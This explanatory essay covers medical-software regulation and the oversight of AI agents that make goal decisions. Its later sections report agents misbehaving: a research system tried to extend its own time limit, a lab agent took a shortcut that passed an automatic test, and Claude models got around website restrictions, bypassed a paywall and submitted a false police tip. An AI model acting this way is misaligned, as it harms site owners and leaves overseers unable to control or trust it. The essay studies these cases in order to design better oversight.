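Makers of medical software generally need the FDA's permission to sell it, and often need it again to make a significant change. This process suits a device that changes every few years, but not software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A 2022 law therefore lets makers ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without another application.

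The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, the maker has to describe the specific changes it intends to make. It also has to explain how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version, and state the results that a version must achieve. Finally, it has to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

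For the X-ray software, a plan might let the maker retrain on images from new types of scanner, but release a new version only if it still catches at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test images. A version that detects a different disease would normally need a new application, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

These plans work much like the approved formula for re-estimating a trading model's parameters. The FDA reviews the goal and the limits once, and later updates are routine. The test is the weak point, because if the maker's 90% refers to patients unlike those at a particular hospital, every update can pass while the software gets worse there.

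Some software needs no permission from the FDA at all. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
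- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The X-ray software fails the first condition. A sepsis alert will often fail the last, because clinicians may not have time to check the reasoning behind it in an emergency.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on these conditions. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation generally counted as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More software can therefore reach hospitals without an outside review of its goals.

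The FDA's rules apply mainly to the companies that make the software, so many of a hospital's own choices fall outside them. The table shows how a hospital could review those choices itself.

| Decision | FDA's role | Review inside the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the X-ray software within its approved plan | Approved in advance | A radiologist compares the old and new versions on the hospital's own past X-rays |
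| The maker adds a second disease | Usually a new application | The same review as for a new purchase |
| The hospital moves the alert threshold within the range the maker allows | None | A clinical safety committee approves it beforehand, for six months or until staffing changes |
| A ward mutes repeat alerts for 12 hours | None | The same committee approves a one-month trial and counts the cases that the muted alerts would have caught |
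| The hospital uses predicted cost to choose patients for extra care | Usually none | A doctor and a patient representative compare how ill the chosen and rejected patients are, before the programme starts and then every year |

The maker's updates can also change the risk that the hospital's threshold represents. Suppose the hospital set its threshold at a score of 40 because patients with that score had a 5% risk of a collapsed lung. After an update, patients who score 40 might have a 9% risk. The hospital would then miss patients with risks between 5% and 9%, whom it had decided to catch, even though it hadn't changed its threshold and the maker had followed its plan. The hospital should recheck the threshold after every update, which it can do only if its contract requires the maker to announce updates.

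## When an AI agent makes or shapes the goal decision

The systems described so far pursue objectives that people wrote as a formula, a label or a number. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to make plans and other software to carry them out, can work from an objective stated in a sentence. Suppose the syrup plant's manager tells an agent to cut the steam bill by 10% and gives it access to the control system.

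Steam costs $90 an hour with the tank at 80 °C. At the prices used earlier, each degree of cooling saves $4 an hour in steam but loses $6 an hour in output. The agent can reach its target by cooling the tank to 77.75 °C, which saves $9 an hour and loses $13.50. This would do what the manager asked but leave the plant $4.50 an hour worse off.

The agent chose an intermediate goal (a cooler tank) and settled a conflict between saving steam and selling syrup. If the control system rejects the new setpoint because it is outside the operators' limit, the agent must also decide whether the rejection is a fault or an instruction to stop. So one sentence from the manager can leave all three kinds of goal decision to the agent.

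### Goal, plan and execution

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and errors can enter at either step. A person who gives an agent a task also gives it discretion over how to do it.

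Checking the result may not reveal a bad plan. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

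An agent can also mistake a constraint for an obstacle. In 2024, Sakana AI introduced a system to automate scientific research. When some of its experiments ran past their time limit during testing, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Reading the full record of what an agent does is rarely practical. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about US presidents' birthplaces. Reading them all would take half an hour at 240 words a minute.

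More detailed instructions help, but they have drawbacks. The laboratory's scientists argued over how much of the method to specify. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, but writing full instructions required the scientists to do much of the thinking first. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse version, and the full version cost more to run. These observations come from one laboratory, so they illustrate the gap but don't show how often it occurs.

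### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how its Claude models, working on real websites during tests and everyday work, ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data they had no permission to take, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

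When a restriction blocks a task, someone has to choose between finishing the task and respecting the restriction. A model that works around the restriction makes that choice itself, and the person who set the task may never learn that there was one. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude obtained vote totals that are normally sold for a fee, though it didn't access or change any voter registration records. A person might have paid the fee, looked for another source or dropped the question.

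Asking a person is usually better than working around a restriction. Suppose asking costs $5 of the person's time, and a workaround could do $50,000 of harm if the restriction is there for a good reason. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above one in 10,000. An agent seldom knows enough about someone else's website to be sure the chance is lower than that, and the harm would fall on the website's owner, who has no say in the agent's decision.

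Submitting the sensitive form was a different kind of failure, because no restriction prohibited it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police marked the tip as spam and didn't investigate it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

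The model chose to submit the form, but people had already decided to let it invent tasks on random live pages. Someone reviewing that decision could have asked which of those pages would be the worst for the model to land on.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes an earlier safeguard. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This safeguard probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because that model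 was supposed to have internet access.

### How overseeing wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having people watch agents more closely is self-defeating, because overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that the overseer needs.

Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Users also do less of the work themselves, so their skills fade, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Newcomers may never acquire those skills. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. Training would then favour agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve, and users would scrutinise those plans even less.

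The evidence for this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite studies linking long use of automation to weaker vigilance and critical thinking. An early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence about whether an engineer would miss a dangerous setpoint. The training loop is a prediction, since the paper is a review and an argument, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't follow any group of overseers to see whether they got worse.

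One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though people may still manage it.

The paper suggests remedies that developers and employers can apply. Developers can have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, require a check before any consequential action, and define in advance what the agent may do without asking. They can also batch finished work so that users judge related actions together. Employers can use planted errors, rotation and independent overseers, much as in a review of goal decisions, and have people regularly do the work without AI. The paper warns that measuring overseers' attention is a form of workplace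 surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.

### Whether reviewing only goal decisions helps

Reviewing only goal decisions would reduce approval fatigue. If an agent takes 400 steps a day, approving each one at 30 seconds takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the agent instead hands back four goal decisions that take ten minutes each, the reviewer needs 40 minutes.

But the reviewer now sees only four of the 400 steps and may become less familiar with the other 396. The fly laboratory's lead researcher, for example, checks one kind of analysis by looking at a plot of leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines on the plot don't, something went wrong in an earlier step. Someone who had only ever approved the choice of method might not think to check the plot.

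Concentrating on goal decisions therefore solves the attention problem but makes the skill problem worse. As a sensible compromise, the reviewer could use some of the saved time for ordinary work, doing the task without the agent for 30 minutes a day and examining ten random steps at a minute each. Including the four decisions, this would take 80 minutes, less than half the time needed to approve everything. Nobody seems to know whether 30 minutes is enough to preserve the skill.

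The random checks also test whether the agent is handing back everything it should. If one in 100 of the remaining steps is really a goal decision, a day's ten checks have about a 10% chance of including at least one. Over 20 working days, the chance rises to 87%.

### Choices an agent must hand back

The first step is to list the choices the agent may not make alone. The first four rows below are the four tests for a goal decision. The other three are included because an agent can reach a goal in ways nobody foresaw.

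| The agent must ask before it... | Example at the syrup plant |
|---|---|
| changes what counts as success | Minimising the steam bill instead of total cost |
| gives up more of one aim for another than its limits allow | Cooling the tank by more than two degrees to save steam |
| settles the meaning of something unexpected | Treating a reading of 88 °C as a sensor fault |
| makes a rule for later cases | Skipping the quality check on all small batches |
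| gets past a refusal, a lock or a missing permission | Looking for another way to change a setpoint that the system rejected |
| affects anyone outside the plant | Emailing a customer to postpone an order |
| does something it can't undo | Draining a tank |

The list describes effects because a list of forbidden acts could easily miss some. The entry "affects anyone outside" would have covered the false police tip, even though nobody had thought of forms.

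The agent may still fail to recognise a choice that is on the list, so other software should enforce as much of the list as possible. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that developers write down the permitted behaviour in advance and that separate software enforce it, pausing at set points for a person's permission or clarification, so that the limits don't depend on the agent's self-restraint. At the syrup plant, such software could easily block outgoing email and hold large setpoint changes for approval, but it would have difficulty detecting that the agent had explained away an odd reading.

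Secondly, the agent must stop and report when its instructions conflict. A useful report is short:

"The instructions are to cut steam by 10% and to fill every order by Friday. No plan found so far does both. Filling every order allows a cut of 4%. The tank will stay at 80 °C until someone decides."

If the agent stops for every small conflict, approval fatigue will return. The manager's answer to one conflict can therefore cover similar ones in future, but it should have an expiry date, like any other lasting rule.

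Third, the agent should log each intermediate goal before acting on it, along with the instruction it serves and what it gives up. An entry might read "lower the tank to 78 °C, to cut steam, losing $12 an hour of output". A reviewer can read a page of these far more quickly than a full record of messages. Someone also has to compare the log with the control system's records, because agents' explanations of their behaviour are often incomplete or wrong, as Passi and Singh point out.

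Finally, people should form a view before they see the agent's recommendation. An agent that leaves a decision to a person can still shape it through which options it presents and how it describes them. A manager who first reads a recommendation of 78 °C will tend to settle near 78. If the manager has already written down 80 °C and a reason, they can examine why the recommendation differs.

Forming a view first has the best evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments on single decisions, in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced their over-reliance on it. They add that users may dislike systems that make them do this. Whether it works as well over months of supervising an agent is unknown.

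Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype for pausing and logging. It shows that software can enforce limits and bring in a person, but not that the person then decides well. The list of choices to hand back and the conflict reports are supported by reasoning and by cases like Anthropic's. No one seems to have tested the four steps together.

A company can at least test its own agent by planting conflicts in a copy of the system. If the agent stops at all 20 planted conflicts, it could still miss up to 15% of similar ones under the 3/q rule, so 20 tests are too few for a dangerous process.

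### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI systems far more capable than themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. They reason, much as in the case for self-driving cars, that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

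Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said Amodei has often argued for human control and the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

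Executives at other companies defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that AI should give people as much power as possible over their own lives. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

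Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the main force in society. He told a Harvard audience that people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, and urged the audience to reject the consensus, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

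Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern society and wants it to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, however efficient the alternative might be. By contrast, he thinks letting AI complete a task from beginning to end is often desirable, and gives the examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. But he would consider slowing or stopping automation that threatens severe job losses, or that lets AI build its successors without adequate human supervision.

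Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. All these companies sell systems that automate more and more work, and each has a commercial interest in seeming the most responsible.

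The two sides' stated positions are closer than they appear, since both reject AI government and sell agents that complete tasks. Amodei's distinction is useful, but it leaves open who makes the goal decisions inside a task. Driving a car involves trading speed against safety, and designing a cancer drug involves deciding which side effects are acceptable. Many small tasks can also add up to something like government, as Robodebt's automated debts did. A company could let an agent design a drug from start to finish and still require it to ask how much liver damage is acceptable in return for a longer life.
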